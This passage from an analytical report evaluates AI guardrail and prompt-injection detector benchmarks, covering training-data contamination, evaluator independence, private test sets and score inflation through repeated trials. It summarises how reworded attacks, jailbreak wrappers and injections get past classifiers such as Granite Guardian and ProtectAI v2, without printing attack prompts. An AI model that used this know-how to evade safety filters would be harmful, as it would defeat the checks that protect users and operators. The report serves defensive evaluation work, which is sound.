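A breakdown by type of prompt gives limited evidence that memorisation alone doesn't explain the drop. It lists 105 of the 145 new prompts, in five groups that mostly rely on indirect wording, and the guardrails misclassified between 77% and 97% of each group. The other 40 are ten harmless prompts and 30 that include direct attempts to override instructions and openly dangerous requests. Subtracting the listed groups from the overall scores suggests that the guardrails classified roughly 80 to 90% of these 40 correctly, though the preprint's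 tables don't match each other well enough for a more exact figure. Young wrote all 145 prompts for the study, so they are equally new, and guardrails that had merely memorised public prompts should have struggled with the blunt ones too.

The guardrails also misclassified 55 to 57% of the public jailbreaks, which developers had been able to train on for at least two years. A difference in difficulty explains both results better than widespread contamination does. The results are averages, though, so Qwen3Guard could be an exception.

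The type of task also differs between the two sets. Jailbreaks make up 700 of the 800 hostile public prompts, but few of the new ones. Meta's model documentation, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes a classifier trained on 14 categories of hazardous content. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this model an F1 of 99.0 on HarmBench's harmful prompts, so it must have caught about 98% of them. Fomin found a similar split between plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. Llama Guard's 21–22% on Young's public set is therefore a poor measure of how well it does the job Meta trained it for.

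Qwen3Guard has the opposite mismatch. Its jailbreak category suits the public set, but most of the new set tests whether a model can judge the intention behind a polite question. Some of Qwen3Guard's drop probably comes from this change of task, although Young's data can't show how much.

### What counts as hostile

Some of the prompts labelled hostile read like ordinary questions. Young's appendix includes a customer asking for a late refund after a death in the family, someone asking which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. A guardrail would lose points for allowing these prompts, even though an operator would probably want it to allow them.

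Young reports almost perfect agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Because so few of the prompts are harmless, that implies the labellers disagreed on only about two of the 145. The preprint doesn't say who they were or whether they knew the intended answers. Knowing that a prompt was meant as an attack could have made it easier for them to agree that it was one.

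The Qwen team's report describes a policy disagreement that affects such prompts. Some benchmarks allow a borderline question on the assumption that the main model will answer it safely, and others require the guardrail to block it at once. Young's labels follow the second policy. A developer who follows the first can check the answer instead of the question, but Young tested only questions.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict, meant for content whose harm depends on context, would suit many of the new prompts. Young doesn't say how the sorting program handled this verdict, and the output formats listed in the preprint include only "safe" and "unsafe". If "controversial" counted as "allow" or as unreadable, the scoring rule could have produced much of the drop. Anyone with the prompts could check this by rescoring Qwen3Guard with "controversial" counted as unsafe.

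Disputed labels in a few groups wouldn't explain the whole gap. If a critic threw out all 48 prompts in the business, borderline and social-engineering groups, and Qwen3Guard had missed every one of them, the model would have caught 45 to 56% of the remaining 87, at least 33 points below its rate on the public set. To explain the rest of the gap by labels alone, the critic would also have to reject many of the 47 prompts framed as research.

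Contamination could still explain part of the drop. The Qwen team trained on more than 1.19 million items, some labelled by people and others generated by language models from seed prompts. The report doesn't name the sources, so an outsider can't search them for Young's public prompts. Developers do train on collections of such prompts. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists one of the two jailbreak collections in Young's test among the training data for that detector, which earlier comparisons call ProtectAI v2.

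### An injection detector faces harmful requests

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) make a second claim about memorisation, this one concerning ProtectAI v2, in *GuardNet*, a preprint on a small detector from the Brazilian company Quickium. In their tests, ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the company, but 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench behaviours, half of them harmful and half harmless. They say that the first set overlaps with public data and present the drop as evidence of memorisation.

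Despite the benchmark's name, the JailbreakBench behaviours are plain requests for something harmful, with no jailbreak wording or planted instructions. Protect AI built ProtectAI v2 to find prompt injections, and its documentation says that the model "does not detect jailbreak attacks". Jacob and colleagues define a harmful request without an injection as benign, so a perfect injection detector would flag none of the 200 prompts. ProtectAI v2 flagged none of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It also caught 0% of harmful requests in Fomin's tests.

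The result is still useful to an operator who wants one filter to catch everything, because it shows that ProtectAI v2 needs a content filter beside it. But it isn't evidence about what the detector memorised.

The perfect score is also weak evidence of overlap with the training data. Neves and colleagues didn't search Protect AI's training data for the 50 prompts. They inferred the overlap because the language model may have reproduced well-known attack patterns. Protect AI released the detector in 2024 and almost certainly never saw the company's private set, so the detector could at most have been trained on similar attacks.

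The 0.000 must come from a single fixed threshold, although Neves and colleagues describe it in their preprint as the best F1 across all thresholds. Flagging every prompt in this balanced set would give an F1 of 0.667, so the best F1 can't be lower than that. The detector's AUC on the same prompts was 0.600, slightly better than chance.

GuardNet's own F1 fell from 0.92 on the private set to 0.71 on JailbreakBench, just above what a model would score by flagging every prompt. In that test, it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Neves and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a threshold tuned on the private set. They don't consider whether the threshold, or the difference in task, could also explain ProtectAI v2's result.

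ProtectAI v2 may well generalise poorly at its own task. Protect AI reports a detection rate of 99.7% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it left out of training. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the documentation for a competing detector, reports that ProtectAI v2 prevented 22.2% of attacks on the agents in AgentDojo when tuned to reduce the agents' usefulness by 3%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% under the same condition. Meta had an interest in that result, but its test did use injections, which ProtectAI v2 is meant to detect.

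### The same requests, plain and altered

A tester can avoid several of these problems by starting from known prompts and changing only how they are expressed. *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) does this with 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. The peer-reviewed study, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers 13 guardrail models and two versions of a general language model instructed to act as a guardrail. The mix of unsafe and safe prompts stays the same throughout, and the labels are hard to dispute because the unsafe requests are blatant.

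The 15 models missed an average of 7% of the unsafe prompts in their plain versions. When Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the same requests by hand in less direct language, the average rose to 30% (both averages calculated from their results). The smallest change made by an automated attack fooled the models 44.5% of the time on average. Rewording alone can therefore lower detection by more than 20 points. However, the plain prompts had been public since 2023, so some of the models may have trained on them, and the rewriting would have removed that advantage too.

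The safe prompts were as informative as the unsafe ones. For one published attack, all four Granite Guardian models caught at least 98% of the unsafe prompts. But when Bassani and Sanchez wrapped the safe prompts in the same attack text, three of the four flagged at least 92% of them in every variant. These three models had apparently learned to react to the attack text, regardless of the prompt inside it.

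Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the attack but kept its logic. They counted a request as missed if any variant got it through, and the four models' miss rates rose from 0–2% to 29–98%. They concluded that the Granite Guardian models and Google's ShieldGemma models may have been trained on this attack or similar ones. Adding attacks to training data is a normal way to build a guardrail, and IBM says it did so for Granite Guardian.

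This drop is better evidence of exposure than a drop between two unrelated sets of prompts, because the requests and the logic of the attack stay the same. But the reworded attack was also more effective against the nine models that Bassani and Sanchez did not suspect of exposure, whose average miss rate rose from 58% to 92% (calculated). Granite Guardian's false alarms on safe prompts make the evidence of its exposure much more convincing. ShieldGemma flagged none of the safe prompts wrapped in the original attack, so the drop is the only evidence that it was exposed.

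Bassani and Sanchez warn that good results don't prove robustness. A guardrail that fails on 100 blatant requests has a weakness, but one that passes might still fail on subtler requests.

### What a sound test of new prompts needs

The public and new sets need the same mix of hostile and harmless prompts, and the tester should report the detection rate and FPR separately for each set. Both sets also need enough harmless prompts to measure the FPR reliably. Young's new set has only ten, so a single false alarm moves the FPR by 10 percentage points.

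Matching the difficulty of the two sets takes more work. A tester can write a counterpart for each public prompt that asks for something equally harmful in the same form and at a similar length. To check the match, the tester can run both sets on a control model whose training ended before the public set came out, as Liu did with the Llama 3.1 judge. If the control's score also falls on the new set, the new prompts are harder.

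The labellers should work from a written policy and see public and new prompts shuffled together, without knowing who wrote each one or which answer its author expects. They should not have written any of the prompts. If they can't agree on a prompt, the tester should leave it out or score it separately. The ranking should also exclude guardrails built for a different task.

With 135 hostile prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points. That is narrow enough to confirm Qwen3Guard's drop but too wide to rank guardrails whose gaps differ by a few points. Halving the margin would take four times as many prompts.

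Even a well-matched test measures only how much a guardrail depends on familiar prompts. To show that training on the test caused the dependence, someone has to train the same model with and without the leaked prompts. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) does this for language models and school mathematics problems. It compares the effect of the leak on the leaked test with the effect on a related test that did not leak:

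contamination effect = (contaminated − clean, on the leaked test) − (contaminated − clean, on the related test)

Suppose a guardrail's clean version catches 70% of public attacks and 35% of new ones, while its contaminated version catches 90% and 36%. An outsider who could test only the contaminated version would see a 54-point gap and might blame all of it on contamination. But the clean version already has a 35-point gap because the new attacks are harder. Contamination accounts for the other 19 points, which is the 20-point gain on public attacks minus the 1-point gain on new ones.

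In the mathematics experiments, larger models showed a larger contamination effect after pre-training and after training on worked examples, but a smaller one after reinforcement learning. How much a leak inflates scores can therefore depend on how the developer trained the model.

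## What makes an evaluation independent

Using an outside tester removes the developer's interest in a high score, but other sources of error can remain, and the tester can add new ones. Young had no guardrail to sell, yet the 57-point drop reported for Qwen3Guard did not separate the effects of new prompts, harder prompts and a stricter policy. Readers therefore need to know what an "independent" evaluation is independent of.

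### Three ways to check a score

Suppose a developer reports that its detector catches 95% of the attacks in a benchmark. An outsider can attempt a reproduction by running the same model with the same code on the same data. If the outsider gets 80%, the developer made a mistake or left out a setting. Getting 95% again confirms the calculation but doesn't rule out that the detector was trained on the benchmark's attacks.

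In a re-evaluation, an outsider tests the released detector on other data. Liu, for example, tested fifteen detectors on agent tool outputs. Such tests can show that a detector fails outside its developer's benchmark, even if the developer's own figure is correct.

A replication tests the claim behind the score from scratch. If the developer says that training on tool outputs makes detectors better at protecting agents, a replication would involve training a new detector that way and testing it on new data. Replication takes the most resources, but only a replication can show that the method works, rather than just one model trained with it.

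Anyone reproducing a score should compare the individual verdicts as well as the total, because two runs can have the same score and still disagree on many items. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (2025), Mozilla.ai asked FlowJudge, a general-purpose judge, whether an agent had called the right function. Three runs on the same data with the same settings each had an F1 of 0.50, but agreement between any two runs was only 0.26 or 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. FlowJudge made about the same number of mistakes each time, but on different items.

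### Four kinds of independence

An evaluation can be independent in four respects:

- **People:** the testers didn't build the guardrail and don't work for its developer.
- **Money:** nobody who profits from the result pays for the test or carries it out. This rules out rivals as well as the developer.
- **Data:** the developer didn't choose the test items and couldn't have trained on them.
- **Configuration:** the testers choose the threshold, template and policy wording by a rule that favours no guardrail.

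More independence is better for the first three, but not always for configuration. A tester who ignores the developer's instructions is completely independent but will probably get a wrong score. A sensible compromise is to use the settings in the developer's public documentation and commit to them before the test.

Giving every system identical settings can also favour some over others. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark run with CeSIA's harness, compared 33 systems from 17 developers, some of them specialised guardrails and the rest general language models instructed to act as guardrails. The team first tried three instructions on the general models. GPT-5.2 classified 93.9% of prompts correctly with a three-sentence instruction and 86.1% with a longer one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% correctly with the short instruction and 84.5% with the longer one.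 The team then used the short instruction for every general model, and they acknowledge that this understates Claude's ability.

### The argument for outside re-evaluation

The case for having outsiders re-evaluate guardrails has four premises:

1. Developers choose the tests on which they report scores.
2. That choice can move a score by more than the gap between competing guardrails.
3. Buyers can't see how the developer made the choice.
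4. Outsiders can correct the result by testing the guardrail themselves.

If all four hold, a buyer should give an outsider's score more weight than the developer's. Each is open to an objection.

Outside evaluators, like developers, choose their tests, and their choices also affect the results. *SoK* (2025), a research paper on jailbreak guardrails, ranks them by the average of five measures, two for protection against attacks and one each for delay, memory use and false positive rate (FPR). Meta's Prompt Guard came first, although the paper warns of possible gaps in its protection. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) ranked Prompt Guard last of eleven systems. Its benchmark, BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, gives no credit for speed or low memory use, which are the main strengths of such a small model.

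No choice of test is neutral, but a developer's choices are all likely to favour its own product, while unconnected outsiders' choices should favour different products. A buyer can compare several outside evaluations to see which results depend on one team's choices.

**The choice of benchmark affects the score.** Liu found that prompt-injection detectors' ranking on BIPIA barely predicted their ranking on AgentDojo. Harmful-content guardrails may be more consistent. Mistral and Waibl et al. used different prompts and metrics, and both found Qwen3Guard-8B well ahead of Llama Guard 4.

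**Buyers can't see what developers leave out.** Careful developers publish a lot about their tests. Mistral's Shieldstral paper gives the settings of its competitors, for example, and a buyer with enough time could work out most of what matters about those tests. But a developer can document every result it reports without mentioning the ones it left out. Training data is often hidden too. *TRACE* lists the data behind Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard only as "in-house", so a buyer can't check either for overlap with a benchmark. Disclosure is possible, since the same list names a specific dataset of 514,617 items for Nvidia's NemotronGuard.

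**Outsiders can correct the result.** This is the weakest premise, because it holds only if outsiders have access to the guardrail and test it properly. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't test the classifiers that Anthropic uses to protect its models, because Anthropic doesn't offer them to the public. Even when outsiders have access, three things can go wrong.

Independent evaluators can misconfigure the model. Young used default configurations, and one version of Granite Guardian apparently gave no readable verdict on many of the hostile prompts, which the developer would probably have noticed.

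Independent evaluators can also apply a different content policy. On the EU AI Act test in *Poly-Guard*, average F1 was 0.130 for the first Llama Guard, 0.478 for Llama Guard 2 and 0.504 for the smallest version of Llama Guard 3. That Llama Guard 3 model scored between 0.46 and 0.55 in all 27 categories, about what random guessing would score on a balanced set. Llama Guard 2 ranged from 0.05 to 0.82, so it detected at least some of the violations. Meta trained none of these models on the Act's rules, and under an unfamiliar policy a guardrail that may be guessing can outscore one that detects some violations.

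Finally, an outside evaluator may be selling or promoting a rival guardrail. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a new guardrail, sets that guardrail's decision thresholds on separate validation data but runs most competitors at default settings. It runs Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe. Each choice is defensible, but most competitors did not get the same tuning as PGuard. Rivals can still find real weaknesses, and they have more reason than anyone to look. Their results are most useful when readers can rerun the tests.

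The argument is a good reason to want outside tests, but it doesn't justify preferring every outside figure to the developer's. An outsider who tests a guardrail on the wrong task, or can't read its output, may report a less accurate figure than a developer who chose a favorable benchmark.

### Independent testers, familiar data

The people and money behind *GuardBench* are clearly independent. Bassani and Sanchez (2024) assembled its 40 safety datasets at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which doesn't sell guardrails. They also published large sets of prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish.

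When the benchmark's public ranking appeared, IBM Research announced the result in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. Its Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, and the Nvidia and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%.

The data were less independent than the testers. By IBM's count, only five of the 40 datasets were new, so developers could have trained on many of the others. IBM researcher Inkit Padhi said the models had done well on benchmarks "we hadn't tested them on", but this doesn't rule out that the models were trained on them. The same two Commission researchers later found a weakness that the ranking hadn't shown. Most of the Granite Guardian models they tested reacted to the text of a known attack even when the prompt inside it was safe.

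IBM published its announcement within about a week of the ranking. A company in fifteenth place would have had no reason to publish one, so buyers tend to hear about independent results from the winners, who also choose which findings to repeat. IBM's article omits Bassani and Sanchez's finding that a general-purpose model of similar size was competitive with specialised guardrails without any extra training.

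Mozilla.ai's comparison of injection detectors had a more serious data problem, because one of the detectors, PIGuard, had been trained on part of the benchmark that supplied the attacks. Mozilla.ai makes a free tool for running other people's guardrails and had no detector of its own in the test. It took its attacks, 11,250 e-mails and 22,550 tables, from BIPIA, and PIGuard's training data included BIPIA's training half. PIGuard was the only detector to do consistently well on both, with an F1 of 0.86 on e-mails and 0.91 on tables. Mozilla.ai described the task as "out-of-distribution" for the detectors it tested, which was wrong for PIGuard.

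Mozilla.ai took all 11,248 of its harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection of chat prompts, because its BIPIA files contained only attacks. Every attack was an e-mail or a table, so a detector could have scored perfectly by flagging anything that looked like one, which is the kind of dataset shortcut that Fomin studied.

PIGuard's precision and detection rate also imply that it flagged about 26% of the harmless prompts, although Mozilla.ai concluded that it was permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. On e-mails, the detector Sentinel had a slightly higher F1 of 0.87 and flagged only about 6% of harmless prompts, but it caught just 2% of the attacks in tables. Mozilla.ai published its code and data, so others can correct the comparison by adding harmless e-mails and tables.

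Writing new prompts doesn't guarantee independent data. Waibl and colleagues used an uncensored Mistral model to generate 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests in their main test. In the first run, Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model, caught about 97% of all the harmful requests, far ahead of every other system. This made them suspicious, so they had an unrelated model reword the 380 requests. Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

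Since only those 380 requests had changed, Ministral must have lost roughly nine points on them (calculated). Waibl and colleagues attribute the loss to a statistical "fingerprint" in the generated text that related models can detect, though they didn't confirm this with a separate test. Without the check, a team with no connection to Mistral would have accidentally published a ranking that favoured a Mistral model.

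### Who pays, and who sells

Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* "in partnership with NVIDIA", whose own guardrails are among those tested. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. It ran every model on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and published the full text of its instructions, so anyone can check the configuration.

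Readers can't check whether the partnership influenced the design. For example, Artificial Analysis tested Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 with reasoning both on and off, while Mistral ran it with reasoning off on the standard benchmarks. Testing both settings is fairer to the model, but a sponsor would also want it. The average weights a dataset of 450 prompts the same as one of 5,083, which could help or hurt any of the models.

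The conflict of interest is more direct when a vendor ranks its own products. According to Waibl and colleagues, Guardrails AI publishes an index of 24 systems in which its own products lead most categories. The result could be honest, but a buyer would need an outside test to know.

A company can also profit from bad results. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* criticises vendors who claim to detect 95 to 98% of attacks, and compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company says that customers have reported large gaps between claimed and actual detection rates, and that it has yet to see a guardrail that can't be bypassed. It advises buyers to hire independent specialists to attack a guardrail before they buy it, a service that Mindgard itself sells.

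The article's criticism fits much of the evidence from other sources, and its advice to ask which datasets a vendor trained on is sound regardless of who gives it. But the article names no guardrail and gives no measured detection rate, number of attacks or false positive rate. Its claims about customers are therefore weaker evidence than the figures it criticises, which at least refer to a test that someone could repeat. A guardrail may also stop most ordinary attacks even if skilled attackers can eventually bypass it.

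BELLS-O has fewer conflicts of interest than these examples. None of its authors is a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. CeSIA lets people use the test software free for noncommercial purposes and offers separate licences to companies, so CeSIA has an interest in the benchmark's popularity but not in which guardrail scores highest.

Claims to be first are common in this field. IBM Research called GuardBench "the first independent measure" of how well guardrails work. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledged GuardBench as an independent predecessor, but described BELLS as the first public benchmark to test guardrails systematically by both severity of harm and sophistication of attack. In an earlier abstract covering 28 systems, Waibl and colleagues called BELLS-O "the first independent operational benchmark", where "operational" means that it also measures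 speed and cost. The current paper covers 33 systems and calls BELLS-O only "an independent operational benchmark". It also drops the abstract's claim that specialised guardrails are about ten times cheaper for content moderation, and says instead that cost depends more on how an operator runs them.

### Are general models better guardrails?

BELLS and BELLS-O share an author and a research centre but reached different conclusions about specialised guardrails. In BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues concluded in 2025 that simply asking a leading general model whether a prompt is harmful works better than buying a specialised guardrail. A year later, in BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised guardrails were as good as the best general models at spotting harmful content.

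BELLS used 330 harmless, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, plus more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. Its score combines three rates:

BELLS score = ¼ × detection rate on jailbreaks + ¼ × detection rate on direct requests + ½ × (1 − FPR)

A program that flagged everything or nothing would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. Nvidia's NeMo was the best specialised system at 0.820, though it was an older general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate instruction. Protect AI's LLM Guard scored 0.700 and Prompt Guard 0.646.

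The last two, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, scored low mostly because they caught only 0.2% and 4.9% of direct requests. Neither tool is built to find plain harmful requests. On jailbreaks alone, LLM Guard caught 79.9%, which would put it fifth of eleven, ahead of the general models DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. The published table appears to have its two detection columns swapped, because Lakera Guard's "adversarial" rate of 66.5% matches its average in the paper's breakdown of direct requests. This doesn't affect the scores, since both columns have the same weight.

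Mariaccia and colleagues argue that testing a jailbreak detector on direct requests is fair because a real filter has to handle every kind of misuse. They are right for a buyer who wants a single filter, but the test can't show that specialised guardrails are worse in general, because it left out most of those built for harmful content. The team deliberately chose systems that GuardBench hadn't covered, which excluded the Granite Guardian models. They added Llama Guard 4, but tested it only on direct requests and gave it no overall score.

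Waibl and colleagues tested each specialised guardrail mainly on the task it was built for, and reported the tasks separately. These are the detection rates, with the FPR in brackets:

| System | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict mode (specialised) | 94.9% (0.0%) | not tested | not tested |
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 89.6% (20.3%) | 95.3% (81.9%) | 95.6% (14.4%) |
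| PIGuard (specialised) | not tested | 72.7% (58.5%) | 92.1% (0.3%) |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% (0.3%) | 88.2% (14.7%) | 69.2% (2.6%) |

On harmful requests, the difference between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b isn't statistically significant, and Qwen3Guard is nearly four times as fast. The choice of guardrails explains more of the reversal since BELLS than improvements in specialised guardrails do. WildGuard, which came out in 2024 and which BELLS could have included but didn't, caught 92.5% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.3%, slightly more than the much newer GPT-5.2 caught (89.5%).

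Llama Guard 4, the only specialised content model in both benchmarks, did poorly in each. It caught about 63% of direct harmful requests in BELLS (calculated from the categories) and 70.4% in BELLS-O. Mariaccia and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may also have had a small advantage in BELLS because it supplied the initial labels.

General models lead on jailbreaks in both benchmarks, but in BELLS-O their lead depends partly on what counts as a false alarm. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as harmless even when it is wrapped in jailbreak text. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of such prompts, and these count as false alarms. An operator might not mind them, because few ordinary users ask for a recipe in the wording of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard would beat every general model if they were compared on detection rate alone.

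Even on that view, most of the specialised detectors still do worse. PIGuard caught 72.7% of jailbreaks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught about 52%, compared with 90.5% for GPT-5.2. Lakera Guard also flagged a fifth of the ordinary harmless requests, which would be a problem for almost any service.

General models did worst on prompt injections, but Waibl and colleagues had asked them whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. BELLS had the reverse mismatch, since it scored jailbreak detectors on plain harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a better instruction might narrow the gap. The two injection datasets were also public, so developers could have trained on them.

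The FPRs on harmful-content tests also need some caution. Waibl and colleagues used 300 clearly harmless prompts and left out borderline ones, so most systems had an FPR below 2%. Qwen3Guard's 0.0% is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3% on prompts like these, and it doesn't measure how often the model would block a nurse asking about overdoses.

### One guardrail, four testers

Qwen3Guard-8B has published scores from its developer, a competitor and two outside testers:

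| Tester | Relation to Qwen | Dataset | Mode | Metric | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Developer | Aegis | Strict / loose | F1 | 91.4% / 76.0% |
| Qwen team, same report | Developer | OpenAI's moderation set | Strict / loose | F1 | 68.8% / 81.3% |
| Calvi and colleagues (Mistral) | Competitor | 13 text benchmarks | Average of both | F1 | 84.0% |
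| Waibl and colleagues | Outsider | 1,400 requests, mostly newly written or generated | Strict / loose | Detection rate | 94.9% / 82.3% |
| Young | Outsider | 1,300 public prompts | Not stated | Accuracy | 91.0% |
| Young | Outsider | 145 new prompts | Not stated | Accuracy | 33.8% |

The table can't show whether outsiders rate the model higher or lower than its developer does, because no two testers used the same dataset, and the outsiders used different metrics from the developer and from each other. The detection rates from Waibl and colleagues correspond to an F1 of about 97% in strict mode and 90% in loose mode (calculated). But 79% of their prompts are harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 88%, which makes the 90% much less impressive than it would be on a balanced set.

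The choice between strict and loose mode can affect a score as much as who runs the test. Switching from strict to loose lowers the score by about 15 points on Aegis and 13 points in the outside test, but raises it by about 12 points on OpenAI's set.

Similar figures can be as misleading as different ones when they use different metrics. Mistral reports an average F1 of 69.1% for Llama Guard 4, and an outside evaluation by Waibl and colleagues reports a detection rate of 70.4%. Converted to F1, the outside result is about 82%.

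The ranking of the two models is more reliable than any of these scores. Mistral puts Qwen3Guard about 15 points ahead of Llama Guard 4. Waibl and colleagues put it ahead by about 24 points in strict mode and 12 in loose mode. To test the developer's own figure, an outsider would have to run Qwen3Guard on the Aegis prompts in strict mode, using the Qwen team's template, and check whether the F1 is close to 91.4%.

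## Open, private and renewed test sets

Outsiders can check the Qwen team's F1 on Aegis only because the Aegis prompts are public, which also lets any developer train on them. Anyone who writes new prompts, as CeSIA's team did for much of BELLS-O, therefore has to decide whether to release them.

Developers can't easily train on a private test set, but readers have to trust whoever keeps it. The keeper can also replace the items from time to time, which keeps the set useful for longer but makes scores hard to compare from one edition to the next.

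Suppose detector A catches 85% of the attacks in the 2025 edition of a test set, and detector B catches 80% in the 2026 edition. B may still be the better detector if the new attacks are harder. The maintainer can check by running A on the 2026 edition, where it might catch only 75%. This is easy if the maintainer has downloaded A, but if A is a hosted guardrail, its vendor may have replaced the old version by then.

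### Private prompts with a public design

In the preprint *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue that a benchmark's content should be private and its design public. The content includes the prompts, labels and scoring rule. The design covers what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. One test they hold up as a model is the face recognition test run by NIST, the US standards institute. Vendors submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on images no vendor has seen and publishes detailed error rates.

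Hiding the scoring rule would be a poor choice for a guardrail benchmark, because readers who don't know how the score weighs false alarms can't tell whether a program that flags everything would score well.

Private prompts can also leak during testing. The keeper of a private test set can run a downloadable guardrail on its own computers, but a hosted guardrail receives every prompt, and Truong and colleagues point out that the provider can log them. After one round of testing, the vendors of hosted guardrails may have a copy of the private set. The keeper then has to renew the items or limit how often each vendor receives them.

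Some researchers want everything public, arguing that hidden parts favour insiders and that benchmarks should deal with contamination by continually adding new items. Others would hide everything, because they care more about measuring real generalisation than about letting outsiders repeat the test. Guardrail benchmarks give a strong reason to publish at least a sample. Readers of Young's appendix can see that some "hostile" prompts were ordinary questions, which no outsider could have noticed if the whole set had been hidden.

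### The keeper's other business

An organization that keeps a private test set may also sell something to the companies whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs private leaderboards. Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models.

Bansal and Maini ran a simulation to see whether such a company could favour its customers without meaning to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played two rival data companies, and each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39% of the time. Neither had leaked test questions to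 its customer.

The judges were language models, not human experts, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale AI's current rankings. Most guardrail tests use fixed labels instead of preferences, but they can have the same problem. If the same people label a test keeper's training data and its test, a guardrail trained on that data will have learned their view of borderline prompts. Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests.

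### Scoring high by trying often

A developer can get an inflated score from a hidden set without seeing a single prompt. Suppose it builds 20 versions of a guardrail, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on the same 500 hidden prompts. The keeper returns only the scores. Chance moves each score up or down, with a typical size of

standard deviation = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*)

where *a* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of prompts. Here it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version scores about 83.3%. The developer can publish that figure truthfully, although the guardrail is no better than the other 19.

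The gain shrinks as the set grows:

| Versions tried | Expected best score, 500 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 12,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 80.8% | 80.4% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 80.9% |

The winning version's score would fall back to about 80% on a new test set. An outsider who measured that drop might blame contamination, even though the developer never trained on the test.

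Real versions of one guardrail tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the highest of 20 scores on 500 prompts would average about 82.4%. Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer often finds a better guardrail, but its score is too high. The developer can correct this by testing the winner once on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

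Renewing a test set makes scores vary more by chance, so developers gain more from trying again and publishing only the best result. On the other hand, Truong and colleagues draw on economic models in which an unpredictable test discourages developers from tuning to it.

### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind concerns chatbots, not guardrails. On Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and these votes are used to calculate public ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the organisers let a few large companies test many unnamed versions in private and publish only the scores they wanted. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and none from academic laboratories.

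Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. To test whether publishing only the best score could improve a model's rank, they submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, so a company that published only the higher rating would have placed above those four models by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, but that gap may include a real difference in quality.

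The paper also simulates more versions, but its results conflict. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20. Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The experiment with identical copies is the most convincing part because it doesn't depend on the simulation or on anyone's account of the organisers' policy.

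Chatbot Arena also shows that renewing a test doesn't stop developers from gaining an advantage by training on its earlier prompts. Its users write new prompts every day, so no developer can memorise the test, but the new prompts resemble the old ones. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. The companies whose models appear most often in Arena collect the most prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of them.

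Singh and colleagues want the organisers to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. A guardrail leaderboard could adopt both rules. Even if its organisers allowed more private versions, publishing every score would show readers that an 83% was the best of 20 attempts.

### Three partly hidden sets

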